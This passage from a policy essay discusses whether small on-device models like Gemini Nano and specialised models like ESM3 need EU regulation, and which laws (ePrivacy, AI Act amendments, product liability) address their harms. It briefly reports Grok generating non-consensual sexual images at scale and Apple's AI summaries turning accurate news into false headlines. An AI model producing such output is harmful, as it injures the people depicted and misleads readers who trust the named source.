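This also weakens regulators' powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An order against a cloud model can end its use in Europe the same day. An order against a local model can stop new downloads and perhaps make the developer delete the copies it controls, but it can't recall the rest.

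For Nano, though, the loss of control probably adds little danger. Someone who wants a small model that nobody supervises can download Gemma 4, the open model behind Nano 4, in a convenient format and retrain it. They could also use the far more capable 31-billion-parameter version. Making Nano's file harder to copy would barely affect what such a person could do, unless Google gave Nano a dangerous ability that freely available models lacked.

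The same lack of oversight protects ordinary users' privacy. A scam detector may need to examine the pages someone visits, and many people would rather not send those to a company's servers. In a follow-up post, That Privacy Guy reported that Google had removed a privacy claim from the description of Chrome's on-device AI setting. The removal is a fair reason to ask Google what has changed, but it isn't evidence that Chrome sends Nano's requests to the cloud.

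Phones also limit how much anyone can do with Nano. Android Authority measured Nano 4 Fast at 19 tokens a second, so a phone running nonstop could write about 8,000 messages of 200 tokens in a day. That would be enough for a small spam campaign, but heat, battery life and Google's quotas would stop an ordinary app long before it sent that many. A copy of the weights on a desktop computer would face fewer limits, and someone with access to a cloud model can run many requests at once.

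### When a small model might deserve strict rules

Nano's modest risks don't show that small models in general are safe. A small model trained on biological data, for instance, may be good enough at biology to worry regulators even if it is poor at everything else.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model trained on protein data. Training it took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The argument relies partly on Annex XIII, which gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider. Legislators probably had biological risks in mind when they chose that example.

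The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which isn't obvious for a system that works with proteins. It would also have to find that ESM3 meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the case for ESM3 is stronger than the case for Nano, because a specialised model could match or exceed the most advanced general models at a dangerous biological task, while Nano is weaker than those models at nearly everything.

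Small image models can also do serious harm when someone builds or tunes them for a single purpose. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* says that image models well behind the frontier are already used for "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people). Wide distribution makes the harm worse. The same analysis describes how xAI's Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X.

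The case that applies most directly to Nano is a small error repeated across millions of devices. Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias. A writing assistant might reinforce gender stereotypes or favour American cultural norms or one side of a political question. One slanted sentence hardly matters, but the effects could add up if millions of people use the same model.

Suppose that each of 140 million devices summarises one message a day, and that one summary in 10,000 is seriously misleading. That would be 14,000 misleading summaries every day. People would make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, but their mistakes would be more varied. Copies of one model tend to make the same kinds of mistake, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

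In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after some of them turned accurate reports into false headlines. The feature misled people who had no reason to distrust the news organisation named on the notification, though it wasn't dangerous in the way that help with a weapon would be.

Röttger and colleagues accept that a model's reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the risks from reach are probably less severe than those of frontier models. But they think harms from reach are almost certainly happening now, in ordinary use, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are. A regulator that looked only at the most capable models would miss the harms from reach.

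### Which laws fit these harms?

For most of these harms, the better response is a law aimed at the harm itself, which can apply to a model of any size. The Chrome download is the clearest example. Hanff argues that it broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. The directive exempts storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Chrome works without Nano, so Hanff thinks the exemption can't apply.

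Google could answer that scam detection is part of the browser people chose to install. That argument is much stronger when someone has turned the feature on than when no human has ever used the profile. Regulators or courts would have to decide the consent question, but they wouldn't need to know how capable Nano is, because the question would be the same if the 4 GB file contained maps.

Frontier rules wouldn't replace these protections. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that the Act doesn't affect the ePrivacy Directive or the EU's main data protection law.

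The amendments also ban AI systems that make fake sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems without adequate safeguards if people can predictably get such material from them without significant technical changes. It has no compute threshold, so it includes small image models that a frontier law would not cover. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

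Small models may still be supervised. The amendments make the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Chrome's Nano features probably qualify, though the rule excludes some regulated products.

Consumer and product law can handle many ordinary errors. If a company advertises accurate summaries and its phones keep producing false ones, consumer authorities can treat the advertising as misleading. The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, also covers software, including AI, and would let people claim compensation if a defect injured them or damaged their property.

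These laws work less well for bias. A slight political slant might influence millions of people without harming any one of them enough to justify a lawsuit, and most would never notice it. Here Röttger and colleagues have a good argument for considering reach. A law could require companies to test widely used models for bias and publish the results, without classifying those models as frontier or testing whether they can help with weapons.

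Biological models are the main exception. Compensation is a poor remedy once a pathogen has spread, so a dangerous model needs testing before release, much as frontier laws require. But it needs testing because of what it can do, regardless of its size or number of users. Legislators could set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as President Biden's 2023 order did, without covering every model that proofreads messages on a phone.
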